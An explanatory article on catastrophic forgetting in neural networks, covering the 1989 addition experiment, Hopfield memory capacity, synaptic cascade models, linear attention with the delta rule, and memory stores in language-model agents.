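# Catastrophic interference: how new learning damages old learning in neural networks and in agents with memory

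## What it means for new learning to damage old learning

Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt and severe loss of what a neural network has learned when the network learns something else. In the standard example, from 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the "ones" addition facts, such as 1 + 4 and 7 + 1, until it got all of them right. When they then taught it the "twos", it learned them but could no longer answer the ones.

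"Interference" is the process by which new learning disturbs old learning, and "forgetting" is the loss that an experimenter measures afterwards. A common measure of forgetting, which *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) uses, is the network's highest accuracy on a task minus its accuracy on that task at the end of all training.

Catastrophic interference reduces a network's accuracy and also makes the network more expensive to update. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data at regular intervals, because the cheaper option of training the existing network on only the new data does not work.

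### How a network holds what it has learned

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that multiplies whatever crosses it. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives and passes a result on, until the network produces an answer. The network has no separate list of facts or rules. Gureckis explains in *Parallel Distributed Processing* that researchers in this tradition offered networks, which store knowledge in their connection weights, as an alternative to the picture of the mind as a computer applying explicit rules to symbols.

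Training needs a measure of error, a number for how far the network's answer is from the right one. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step.

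A network with only two weights can show how new learning damages old learning. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 1, and it has learned to give the correct answer of 2 for the input (1, 1). It now has to learn to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Its current output is 1, so the squared error is 4. Only w₁ affects this output, since the second input is zero, and the gradient of the squared error with respect to w₁ is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent raises w₁ from 1 to 1.4. This improves the new answer from 1 to 1.4 but moves the old answer from the correct 2 to 2.4. By the time w₁ reaches 3, the new answer is correct and the old answer has risen to 4.

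The error counted only the new item, so nothing in the procedure protected the old one. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 get both items right, and training that kept alternating between the two items would have reached them. Such training is called interleaved because it mixes old and new items, whereas sequential training moves from one set of items to another without going back. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, writes that standard networks need interleaved training, in which the whole set of patterns is presented repeatedly and the weights change in small increments until they suit all of it. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) notes that most deep networks still learn this way, from batches drawn at random from a fixed dataset.

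If we add a third item to the two-weight network, with input (0, 1) and right answer 5, no pair of weights satisfies all three items, so no order of training will help. The network has reached its capacity, which is the most information, or the most items, that a system can hold and still recall. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical capacity of 2 to 4 bits per weight for modern language models. At that rate, a model with a billion weights would hold between 250 and 500 megabytes.

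### Why anyone would share weights

A lookup table keeps each item in its own row, so adding a row leaves the others unchanged. But it returns nothing for an item that nobody entered, or for a damaged or misspelt query. French places lookup tables at one end of a spectrum, where they are completely stable but cannot generalise, and standard networks at the other, where they cope with new and degraded inputs but are easily disrupted.

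Both properties of the network come from how it represents items. The simplest code gives each item its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is instead a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps to code many items. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) pointed out in *Distributed Representations* that a pattern that is not currently active does not exist anywhere in the network. The network can recreate the pattern because earlier training adjusted the connections, but each connection helps to store many patterns, so no pattern has a location of its own.

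Their example of this benefit is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, so the change also makes the network more likely to infer that gorillas like onions, though nobody programmed it to. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections cancel the part of the change that applies to apes in general, and the liking for onions is again specific to chimpanzees.

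When the items are unrelated, the same spillover is harmful and is called interference. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that patterns with no overlap would prevent interference altogether, but would also prevent generalisation. They hoped that learning would spread each new item over many tiny weight changes, which would add up for the intended item and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones. Results from McCloskey and Cohen's network, and from those Roger Ratcliff tested in 1990, showed that this hope was too optimistic.

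A learning system has to keep what it has learned (stability) while remaining able to learn more (plasticity), and improving one often reduces the other. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, freezing all the weights gives perfect stability but prevents learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes the two corresponding failures, catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity. In loss of plasticity, the changes from earlier learning make a network less and less able to learn.

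Researchers disagree about how strict the trade-off is. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* describes the two requirements as pulling shared weights in opposite directions. Marek and colleagues doubt that the conflict is inherent. They think a large model with spare capacity should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on the old, provided that the training objective includes something that holds those predictions in place. The two-weight network gives their view some support. The weights 3 and −1 add no error on the old item, but training finds them only if the old item still counts towards the error.

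### When forgetting is catastrophic

People forget too, so forgetting alone is not a flaw in a network. The human comparison comes from a 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood, whose subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Learning the second list damaged their memory of the first, but gradually. According to van de Ven and colleagues, McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because the loss in their network was so much worse than the loss in people.

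People also keep what they know without constant reminders. French gives the example of a grandfather's kitchen table, still remembered vividly after twenty years out of sight and thousands of other tables. A standard network no longer trained on that table would be at risk of forgetting it. Catastrophic forgetting therefore differs from ordinary forgetting in degree, because a small amount of new learning causes faster and more extensive loss.

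People and neural networks also differ less sharply than the early papers suggested. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave about 300 people and a matching set of simple networks the same task. Both learned where six plants belonged on a dial in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between the two positions. They then learned six new plants, for which the angle was either the same or different by 30 or 180 degrees. Finally, they returned to the first six.

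Networks that had learned the 30-degree change applied the new angle to the old plants, completely losing the old rule. Those that had learned the 180-degree change showed no interference. Similar tasks did more damage than dissimilar ones because the network reused its existing representation for a similar task and built a separate one for a very different task. People followed the same pattern in a milder form. In the 30-degree group, excluding those who never learned the second rule, 47.5% switched to the new angle when they returned to the old plants. Those who switched had also been quicker than the rest to use the similarity between the tasks, and were better at working out the winter position of a plant when they had never been given that answer (81% accuracy against 69%). This was one artificial task in one short session, so it hardly shows that people forget as networks do over a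 lifetime. But it does suggest that generalising causes some interference in both people and networks.

Today's large models go through several stages of training on very different kinds of data. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that this could not work if each stage wiped out what the model had learned in the one before. The essay attributes much of the reduction in forgetting to scale and broad initial training, but does not claim that the problem has gone away.

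### Three ways in which more experience does harm

A system can get worse after learning more for different reasons. The evidence below falls under three causes, each needing a different remedy.

One is a full store, as when the two-weight network has to fit a third item. Fitting one item better then means fitting another worse, regardless of the order of training or how carefully someone mixes old and new items. The only remedies are a larger store or a decision about what to leave out.

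New training can also cause forgetting by moving shared weights even though the network still has room. This happened with the addition facts, and with the two-weight network when it had only two items to hold. Van de Ven and colleagues describe a check in which the same network is trained on both tasks interleaved. If it learns both, limited capacity cannot explain why it lost one of them under sequential training. The literature does not always distinguish this kind of forgetting from the kind caused by a full store. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem*, for example, attributes forgetting to a later task overwriting the "capacity" that an earlier task used, which sounds like a shortage of space even where there is none.

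Interleaved training can show that a network had room for everything, but forgetting may not account for the whole gap between interleaved and sequential training. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* reports a benefit from seeing data simultaneously even when the successive portions all come from the same distribution. It is also an open question whether forgetting is intrinsic to gradient training on a changing stream of data. Most proposed cures treat it as intrinsic, but *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explores whether it is partly a side effect of poor representations, which better ones might reduce.

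The remaining cause is an external store that supplies wrong or misleading records. It arises in language model agents, programs in which a model trained to predict text carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using a website. Many of these agents have a memory bank, a store of text records outside the model's weights. Software picks the records most similar to the current task and puts them into the prompt, the text that the model reads. New learning in the memory bank therefore changes what the model reads without changing its weights.

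A plain memory bank is much closer to the lookup table than to the network. Adding a record leaves every older record intact, so the harm comes at retrieval. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when a retrieved task closely resembles the current one, the agent tends to produce a closely similar result, including any mistakes. If the agent stores that result, it can retrieve the mistake in the next task. A good old record may also go unread because newer records have taken the few places in the prompt. This looks like forgetting, since the agent fails at something it used to manage, but deleting the bad record may be enough to repair it, whereas no such deletion would restore the ones addition facts to the network.

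An agent resembles a network more closely when it does more than store records. Some agents have a language model rewrite their experience into shorter lessons, which can permanently destroy the original wording. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports agents that eventually performed worse with their repeatedly rewritten memory than with no memory. Even so, the rewriting changed text that a person can read, and it involved no gradient step.

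That readability is a large part of why builders prefer external stores. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes that when memory is in the weights, it is hard to find where a user's birthday is stored, hard to delete it, and adding another fact takes a lot of resources. The preference for external stores may not last. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes training a user's memory directly into a model's weights, so the agent doesn't have to carry it as text on every turn. The model did well on recent material but forgot facts as they aged, so its designers kept a text store to check its answers.

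## Associative memories beyond their capacity, from 1982 to linear attention

Overfilling a memory is the easiest cause of loss to study exactly, because some networks learn simply by adding to their weights, and theorists can calculate the point at which they fail. The best known of these networks are associative memories, which return a whole stored pattern when given part of it. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gives the example of a memory that holds the reference for a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier. It should return the full reference from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", and ideally even from the misspelling "Vannier".

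### How Hopfield's network stores a pattern

The network has N units, each connected to all the others. Each unit is on (+1) or off (−1). Hopfield used 1 and 0, but ±1 makes the sums simpler. When a unit updates, it turns on if its total weighted input from the others is positive and off if it is negative. The units update one at a time, in random order.

A pattern is a list of N values, one per unit. To store it, the network changes every weight once:

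new weight between i and j = old weight + (value of i × value of j) / N

The network slightly raises the weight between two units that have the same value in the pattern and slightly lowers the weight between two units that have different values. Unlike gradient training, this rule uses no measure of error. The network makes the same change whether or not it already recalls the pattern, and regardless of how the change affects the patterns already stored.

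The network recalls a pattern by updating its units until none of them changes. Hopfield showed that this process ends because each update lowers a quantity he called energy. If the network holds only a few patterns, the states it settles into are mostly the stored patterns. In simulations with 30 units and five patterns, it settled into the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time when at most five units were wrong at the start. With 12 wrong, the figure fell to 20%.

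### Why recall fails

In *Storage Capacity in Associative Networks for (Near) Perfect Recall*, Kleinfeld (2005) assumes the network is already in one of its stored patterns and splits the input to a single unit into two parts.

One part, the signal, comes from the pattern itself. Each of the other N − 1 units pushes the unit towards its correct value by 1/N, and these pushes add up to almost exactly 1.

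The other part, the crosstalk, comes from the remaining patterns, which changed the same weights. With p patterns in total, it is the sum of (p − 1)(N − 1) contributions. If the patterns are unrelated, each contribution is equally likely to be +1/N or −1/N, so they mostly cancel. But a sum of M random steps typically ends up about √M steps from zero, so the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about √(pN)/N = √(p/N).

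As a network stores more patterns, the signal stays at 1 but the crosstalk grows. In a network of 1,000 units, the standard deviation of the crosstalk is 0.1 with 10 patterns, 0.22 with 50 and 0.37 with 138.

A unit flips to the wrong value only if the crosstalk outweighs the signal. With 138 patterns, the crosstalk must be at least 2.7 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens to three or four units in 1,000. Each wrong unit then sends a wrong value to all the others. That weakens their signal, so a few more of them flip, and we can't tell from the simple calculation where this stops.

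Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated the storage capacity of very large networks, using methods that physicists had developed for disordered magnets. A network of N units has a stable state very close to each stored pattern as long as it stores no more than about 0.138N patterns. At that limit, about 1.5% of the units in each of these states are wrong, and above it the states disappear. A network of 1,000 units can therefore store 138 patterns and recall each with about 15 units wrong. With a few more patterns, it drifts far from a stored pattern even if it starts exactly there.

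The capacity of 0.138N allows for some errors, and a stricter standard gives a much lower one. Kleinfeld calculates that if at most one unit in one pattern may be wrong, the network can hold N/(4 ln N) patterns, or about 36 for 1,000 units. Earlier proofs had put the limit for exactly stable patterns at N/(2 ln N), far below Hopfield's own estimate of about 0.15N. Amit and colleagues showed that the two results are compatible, because errors become very rare a little below 0.138N. With 50 patterns in 1,000 units, their formula gives about four wrong units per million.

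Recall also collapses less suddenly in small networks than the theory for large ones suggests. When Hopfield stored 15 patterns in 100 units, the network recalled about half of them with fewer than five errors and settled into quite different states for the rest.

When an associative memory is overloaded, the newest patterns fail along with the oldest. The weights are a sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms, so nothing in the network marks one pattern as more recent than another. In *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks*, Pereira-Obilinovic, Aljadeff and Brunel (2021) explain this by symmetry. If all the patterns are statistically alike, then in a large network the conditions that make one irretrievable make all of them irretrievable. When the addition facts were lost, by contrast, the network had capacity to spare and the newest items survived.

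A network's weights can still hold enough information to recognize a pattern that the network can no longer recall. Hopfield overloaded a network of 100 units with 500 patterns, and none of them was stable, so recall failed completely. Yet the units changed more slowly at first when the network started from a stored pattern than from an unfamiliar one, and this difference was usually enough to tell the two apart.

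### Capping the weights

A network that keeps learning needs some way to forget old patterns. Hopfield noted that limiting the weights would be enough. For example, each weight might be restricted to whole numbers from −3 to 3, with each new pattern moving it up or down by one. A weight already at 3 stays there when a new pattern would raise it, but drops to 2 when one would lower it. Hopfield found that a 100-unit network of this kind keeps its recent patterns, with slightly more noise, while much older patterns stop being stable.

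*A memory which forgets* (Parisi, 1986) applies the same idea to Hopfield's network by setting a maximum synaptic strength (a synapse is a connection between nerve cells, and its strength corresponds to a weight). With suitable settings, the network forgets old patterns automatically and never reaches the total confusion of an overloaded Hopfield network.

The cap causes forgetting because it can leave weights with different histories at the same value. If the cap is 3, a weight that moved up from 2 ends at 3, as does one that was already there when a step up came, and the value no longer shows which happened. Each time a weight hits the cap, it loses some information about its past, and the effects of older patterns have had more time to disappear this way.

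The random steps also determine the best height for the cap. After p unrelated patterns, an uncapped weight has typically moved about √p steps from zero. When a Hopfield network reaches its limit of 0.138N patterns, that distance is about 3.7 steps for 100 units, close to Hopfield's cap of 3, and about 12 steps for 1,000 units. A much higher cap would take effect only after the network had overloaded, while a much lower one would make it forget sooner than necessary.

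A capped network can hold a number of patterns proportional to its size, but only if each weight can take more distinct values as the network grows. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) gives the requirement as about √N values per weight. This is easy for a computer but may not be for a brain, whose synapses have at most 26 distinguishable strengths, according to an estimate quoted in the paper.

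A gentler alternative is to shrink every weight by a fixed percentage before adding each new pattern. Older patterns are then stored more weakly than newer ones, which breaks the symmetry behind total collapse. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues studied a network of this kind. It recalled recent patterns as steady states and older ones as states that fluctuated chaotically but still resembled the original. When a pattern became too old, the network recalled a more recent one instead.

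### Memories in two-state synapses

The severity of the problem became clear around 1990, when a project led by Daniel Amit tried to put an associative memory on an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store practically nothing (Fusi, 2021, *Memory capacity of neural network models*). Amit and Fusi traced this to the assumption in 1980s theory that weights could grow without limit.

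They analysed the opposite extreme, a synapse with only two strengths, weak and strong. Each new memory randomly assigns every synapse one of these strengths as a target, and each synapse is set to its target with probability q. Setting a synapse erases what it held before, because a synapse set to strong ends up the same whether it was previously weak or strong.

Now follow one memory. When it arrives, it sets a fraction q of the synapses. Each of these still carries the memory only if no later memory has reset it, and it survives any one later memory with probability 1 − q. After t further memories, the fraction that still carries the trace is

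q(1 − q)^t

which for small q is close to q × e^(−qt).

Whether anyone can detect this trace depends on the noise. With N synapses, the trace has a size of about qN × e^(−qt), while random variation in the synapses has a size of about √N. Dividing one by the other gives the signal-to-noise ratio, q√N × e^(−qt). If we count a memory as lost when this ratio falls to 1, and set all constant factors to one, the lifetime is

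t = ln(q√N) / q

With q = 0.1 and a million synapses, q√N is 100, its natural logarithm is 4.6, and a memory lasts until about 46 more have been stored. With a trillion synapses, a million times as many, q√N is 100,000, the logarithm is 11.5, and the lifetime is about 115 memories, only two and a half times as long.

N is now the number of synapses, whereas in Hopfield's network it was the number of units. Fusi reconciles the two by explaining that the formula applies only to independent synapses. A Hopfield network of 1,000 units has about a million connections, but any two units receive nearly the same inputs, so their synapses do not vary independently. Only the 1,000 or so synapses leading into a single unit count as independent.

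The lifetime is also optimistic because it assumes an ideal observer who can read the strength of every synapse, whereas a real network has to extract the memory through its own activity. Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, point out that the lifetime applies to recognition, the ability to tell that an experience has happened before, and that full recall fails sooner.

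A smaller q makes memories last longer, since fewer synapses change each time. The formula gives the longest lifetime, √N/e, when q = e/√N, where e is about 2.718. That is about 370 memories for a million synapses and 370,000 for a million million, far above the earlier 115. But the memory is barely detectable even when new. Its signal-to-noise ratio starts at 2.7 however many synapses there are, compared with 100 for a million synapses at q = 0.1. The choice of q therefore sets the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Fusi and colleagues object that such faint initial memories do not match experience, since people's memories are vivid at first and then fade.

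According to Fusi, replacing two-strength synapses with ones that have to pass through m levels of strength extends the memory lifetime by a factor of at most m², and the lifetime still grows only as the logarithm of N. Even this gain depends on an accurate balance between strengthening and weakening. In simulations by Fusi and colleagues with 15 levels, a modest imbalance removed much of the benefit.

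### Synapses that become harder to change

Fusi and colleagues looked for a synapse that changes easily to store a new memory but can also retain what it has already stored. Their cascade model keeps the two strengths and adds a series of hidden states behind each one. In the top state, a synapse always switches strength when a new memory requires it. The probability of switching halves with each state further down the series.

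When a new memory requires an already strong synapse to be strong, the synapse may move one state deeper, which makes it harder to weaken. If a synapse switches between strong and weak, it goes to the top state for its new strength, where it is easy to change again. A synapse therefore becomes harder to change when several memories in a row require the same strength. At any moment, the network has some synapses that can quickly store new memories and others that retain old ones for longer.

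With simple two-state synapses, a memory's trace decays exponentially, losing the same proportion with each new memory. With a mixture of fast and slow synapses, the trace instead shrinks as a power law, 1/t^k, where t is the number of memories stored since, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If the signal-to-noise ratio starts at √N and falls as 1/t^k, it reaches 1 when t = N^(1/(2k)), so the memory's lifetime grows as a power of N instead of its logarithm.

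Fusi and colleagues found k = 3/4 in their simulations, which gives a lifetime that grows as N^(2/3). The same paper also derives √N from a more general argument about how slow the slowest state can be, and Fusi's later review uses √N together with a decay of 1/t. Growth as √N is therefore the safer claim for very large N, while N^(2/3) describes the sizes they simulated.

Fusi and colleagues supposed that a synapse receives an instruction to change every five seconds. With a million two-state synapses that always obey, a memory lasts about 30 seconds. With a billion, it lasts about a minute. For power-law forgetting with k = 3/4, they gave about 14 hours and almost 60 days for the same two sizes, but these figures leave out constant factors that make a large difference. The formula they fitted to their own simulations, with the 15 hidden states they recommend for a million synapses, gives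 about 870 instructions, or a little over an hour. The memory also starts with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 160, so the cascade still beats the longest-lasting two-state synapse in both lifetime and initial signal-to-noise ratio.

The cascade requires extra machinery in every synapse. The number of hidden states needs to grow only as the logarithm of N, but each additional state slightly weakens new memories, because fewer synapses are in the flexible states at the top. The complexity of individual synapses accounts for only part of the gain. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* notes that a population of plain two-state synapses, some with a high q and some with a low one, gives lifetimes that grow as the same power of N. The cascade still does significantly better in actual numbers.

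### From the square root of N to nearly N

For memory lifetime to grow faster than √N, memories must decay more slowly than 1/t, but there is a limit to how slow the decay can be. *Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) treats a weight as the sum of all its past changes, each multiplied by a factor that shrinks with age. If the changes are random, the variance of the weight is the sum of the squares of these factors. With a factor of 1/√t, the squares are 1/t, and their sum grows so slowly that the weight stays within a reasonable range. With any slower power law, the weight grows without bound, as models in the 1980s unrealistically allowed. A decay of 1/√t corresponds to k = 1/2, which makes the lifetime proportional to N.

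Benna and Fusi explain how a synapse could produce this decay by comparing it to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker represents the strength of the synapse. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to that beaker, and weakening it removes some. Liquid then flows through the tubes to even out the levels, so the change spreads along the row. The distant beakers hold a record of older changes and continue to influence the first as liquid flows back.

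With identical beakers, the level in the first one falls as 1/√t, as required, but the row has to be very long because the number of beakers grows as the square root of the number of memories. Benna and Fusi shorten the row by merging beakers, so that each is twice as large as the one before. This alone makes the decay too fast, at 1/t. Making each tube half as wide as the previous one slows the decay to 1/√t again. The number of beakers now grows only as the logarithm of the longest lifetime. In a real synapse, each beaker would be a chemical process, and the slowest processes would take far longer to respond than the fastest.

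The following comparison uses the growth rates collected in *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory*, ignoring constant factors.

| Type of synapse | What each synapse has to hold | Signal-to-noise ratio of a new memory | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at about √N | about √N values | at most √N | N |
| Two-state, changes easily | 2 values | √N | log N |
| Two-state, changes rarely | 2 values | does not grow with N | √N |
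| Cascade | about log N hidden states | √N / log N | √N / log N |
| Linked beakers | about log N variables, each with up to √(log N) values | √(N / log N) | N / log N |

The linked beakers come close to the capped network's lifetime without needing any finely graded part, but they still need many internal states. Fusi reports a result by Lahiri and Ganguli that no synapse with M internal states can give a lifetime longer than about M√N. To approach N, a synapse therefore needs at least √N internal states, just as the capped synapse does. The beakers have enough because a few variables with a few values each can combine into a very large number of joint states. The sizes also need careful tuning, and if strengthening and weakening become unbalanced, the whole memory curve shifts downwards.

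*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) suggests that this kind of complexity could also ease the conflict between stability and plasticity in artificial networks. All these lifetimes, however, are for random, unrelated memories. Theorists choose such memories largely because they make the calculations possible. Fusi defends the choice by arguing that a good memory system would first remove whatever a new experience shares with older ones and store only the rest.

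A network can also store more patterns if each one uses fewer units. If only a small fraction f of the units are active in any pattern, and storing it changes only the connections between active units, each pattern changes about f² of the connections. In the best case, the number of patterns can grow almost as the square of the number of units. But each pattern contains less information and starts out weaker, so this capacity can't be compared directly with that for Hopfield's patterns.

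### The same sums inside a language model

Some recent language models use the additive rule again. A transformer, the usual design for language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention layers let each token draw on earlier ones. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers called a key, a value and a query. The key is a label for the value, which is the stored content, and the layer uses the query to look up stored values.

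Standard attention keeps the key and value of every token it has processed. It compares each query with all the keys and returns a mixture of the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. New tokens don't overwrite old ones, but the store grows with the text, and the total computation grows with the square of the text's length.

Linear attention replaces this growing list with a single matrix of fixed size. To write a token, the layer multiplies each number in the value by each number in the key and adds the products to the matrix. To read, it multiplies the matrix by the query. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that, apart from a normalisation step, this is the same as a design Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, in which one network writes the weights of another while both are running. The written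 weights are called "fast weights" because they change with every token, while the ordinary weights stay fixed after training.

Linear attention's update rule is very nearly Hopfield's. Hopfield's network multiplies a pattern by itself and adds the result to its weights. Linear attention does the same with a value and a key. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) draws the same connection and attributes the limited memory of plain linear attention to this additive rule.

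The crosstalk is easy to see with two tokens. Suppose their keys, k₁ and k₂, both have length 1, and their dot product, which measures their overlap, is 0.6. Their values are v₁ and v₂. After the layer has written both, a query equal to k₁ returns each value multiplied by the overlap between its key and the query:

v₁ + 0.6 v₂

The result contains the correct value at full strength, plus part of the other value. The other value is absent only if the keys are at right angles, so that their dot product is zero. But in a space of d dimensions, at most d keys can all be at right angles to each other.

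Schlag and colleagues tested this limit by giving small models lists of key-value pairs and then asking for the value that belonged to one of the keys. With 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. When they expanded the keys to 128, 256 and 384 dimensions, errors began at about as many pairs as there were dimensions. Standard attention did better than all the linear versions, though it was hard to train fully with more than 500 keys.

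A limit of about d is much higher than Hopfield's 0.138N. Hopfield's patterns were random, so they interfered with one another from the start. The attention layer learns its keys during training and can keep them from interfering as long as there are no more keys than dimensions.

### Correcting the matrix instead of adding to it

A text often gives new information about something it has already mentioned, and the additive rule handles this badly. If the layer writes two different values under exactly the same key, a query for that key returns their sum. Schlag and colleagues replaced the rule with the delta rule, a method of error correction from 1960. Before writing, the layer reads what the matrix currently returns for the key. It then writes only the difference:

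new matrix = old matrix + β × (new value − value currently returned) × key

For each token, the model computes a number β, between 0 and 1, that sets how much of the difference the layer writes. When β is 1 and the key has length 1, the new value completely replaces the old one.

In the two-token example, the matrix holds v₁ under k₁ when the second token arrives. Reading with k₂ returns 0.6 v₁, because of the overlap, so the layer writes v₂ − 0.6 v₁ under k₂. A query for k₂ now returns exactly v₂. But the correction also affects k₁, to the extent of their overlap. A query for k₁ returns v₁ + 0.6 (v₂ − 0.6 v₁), which is

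0.64 v₁ + 0.6 v₂

The delta rule makes recall of the newest item exact, but the correction that achieves this damages the older item further. Under the additive rule, k₁ returned its own value at full strength with some of v₂ mixed in. Under the delta rule, it returns only 64% of its own value, with the same amount of v₂ mixed in as before.

The two-weight network lost its first item in the same way, because the delta rule is a gradient step on the error for the current token alone. Like that network, a matrix with two-dimensional keys can hold both items exactly. Writing the two pairs alternately would shrink the remaining error by 40% with every write, but the layer processes its text only once. A smaller β would preserve more of the older item but store less of the new one. With β at 0.5, k₁ returns 0.82 v₁ + 0.3 v₂, but k₂ returns only half of v₂, plus 0.3 v₁.

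In practice the benefits of correction outweigh this damage. Schlag and colleagues gave models 40 pairs drawn from only 20 keys, so that many keys later received new values, and asked for the latest value. The additive rule failed even though the matrix had room for all 20 keys, and the delta rule performed best among the methods they compared.

They then trained language models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step (lower is better). The texts were longer than the matrices could hold without interference. In the larger of two model sizes, standard attention scored 29.6, additive linear attention 33.0 and the delta rule 31.5. The delta rule therefore closed a little under half of the gap between additive linear attention and standard attention.

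The difference was far greater when the matrix carried over from one stretch of text to the next without a reset. The additive model broke down, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta-rule model scored 29.4 with a matrix of the same size. This is Hopfield's overload in a working language model, and the delta rule prevented it by removing old content as it wrote new content. A larger store still helped. Transformer-XL, which keeps a list of past states, scored 65.5 when its store was as small as the matrix and 25.5 when its store was almost 50 times as large.

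### Gates and decay in later models

The delta rule removes old content only where a new key overlaps with it. If a text changes subject, content from the previous subject may stay in the matrix indefinitely, taking up dimensions that the new subject could use. Many later designs therefore add a gate that fades everything in the matrix by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 before each write.

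*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) shows that a family of efficient language models fits this description, including RetNet, Mamba2, Gated Linear Attention and Gated DeltaNet. They all keep a matrix of fixed size and differ mainly in how they update it. Gated Linear Attention computes a separate decay rate for each row, so one part of the matrix can fade quickly while another persists. Gated DeltaNet first decays the whole matrix, then uses the delta rule to correct what it returns for the current key. Titans, another recent design, also lets its memory decay and adds momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next.

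With a constant gate of 0.9, anything in the matrix shrinks to 0.9^t of its original strength after t more tokens, so only about 1% is left after 44 tokens. A two-state synapse with q = 0.1 follows the same curve. In the two-token example, the gate makes recall of the older item slightly worse. If the matrix fades to 0.9 of its strength before the second write, k₁ returns 0.576 v₁ + 0.6 v₂.

Gates are useful because the model can learn when to apply them. Parisi's cap and the two-state synapse forget at a rate set in advance, whatever the memories contain. Gated Linear Attention computes its decay rates from the text, so it can leave the matrix almost unchanged while processing material needed later and clear it when the subject changes. Gates don't increase the matrix's capacity, but training can teach the model to discard the material least likely to be needed. The random patterns in the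 classical theory gave no basis for such a choice.

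## The experiments of 1989 and 1990 that exposed the problem

The network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on addition facts lost them even though it had capacity to spare, unlike an overloaded Hopfield network, which loses its patterns because it has exceeded its capacity. Researchers already knew that new learning would disturb old learning in a network with shared weights, but they tended to describe the effect as mild or easy to avoid.

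In the 1980s psychologists built networks that learned the past tenses of English verbs or the pronunciation of written words. They had little occasion to see catastrophic interference because they trained most of these networks on all the examples mixed together. Children, however, meet different words and number facts at different times, so McCloskey and Cohen trained a network in stages.

### Ones, then twos

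Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network with the same settings, so *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* describes it in detail. It had 28 input units for the problem, 24 output units for the answer and 50 hidden units between them. Each unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, which makes 2,600 weights. The training method was backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradient for every weight in a network with hidden units.

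Each digit in a problem had 12 input units, of which three neighbouring ones were active. The first to third were active for 0, the second to fourth for 1, and so on. Four more units represented the operation. The problems 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 therefore shared six of their seven active input units, although they needed different answers.

The ones set contained 17 facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on these until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target value, which took about 35 passes through the set. They then trained it on the 17 twos facts and tested it on both sets after each pass. They used a lenient standard, counting an answer as correct if the output was closer to the pattern for the right number than to that for any other number.

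After one pass through the twos, the network answered 57% of the ones correctly, and after two passes 30%. The figure was down to 20% by the fifth pass and 1% by the tenth. By the fifteenth, the network could not answer any of them. Two facts, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, belonged to both sets, so the network was still practising them, yet even these suffered badly in the first passes. (The final count of zero presumably leaves them out, since the network had to learn them again as twos.)

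McCloskey and Cohen also trained the same kind of network on problems drawn at random from all 81 addition facts for the digits 1 to 9, and it learned all of them. The ones and twos together make up only 32 facts, so the network had ample room for both sets and lost the ones because of the order of training.

### Two lists of word pairs

Nobody had measured how much addition people forget under the same conditions, so McCloskey and Cohen also simulated Barnes and Underwood's experiment with syllables and adjectives. Psychologists call this design the AB-AC task because people learn to pair each cue (A) with one response (B) and then with another (C).

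*APECS* (McLaren, 1993) gives the human results from Barnes and Underwood's experiment. People learned the eight pairs of the first list perfectly, then practised the second list until they got more than 90% right. When they were asked for the first list again, recall had dropped to about half. Control groups suggested that time alone did not account for the drop.

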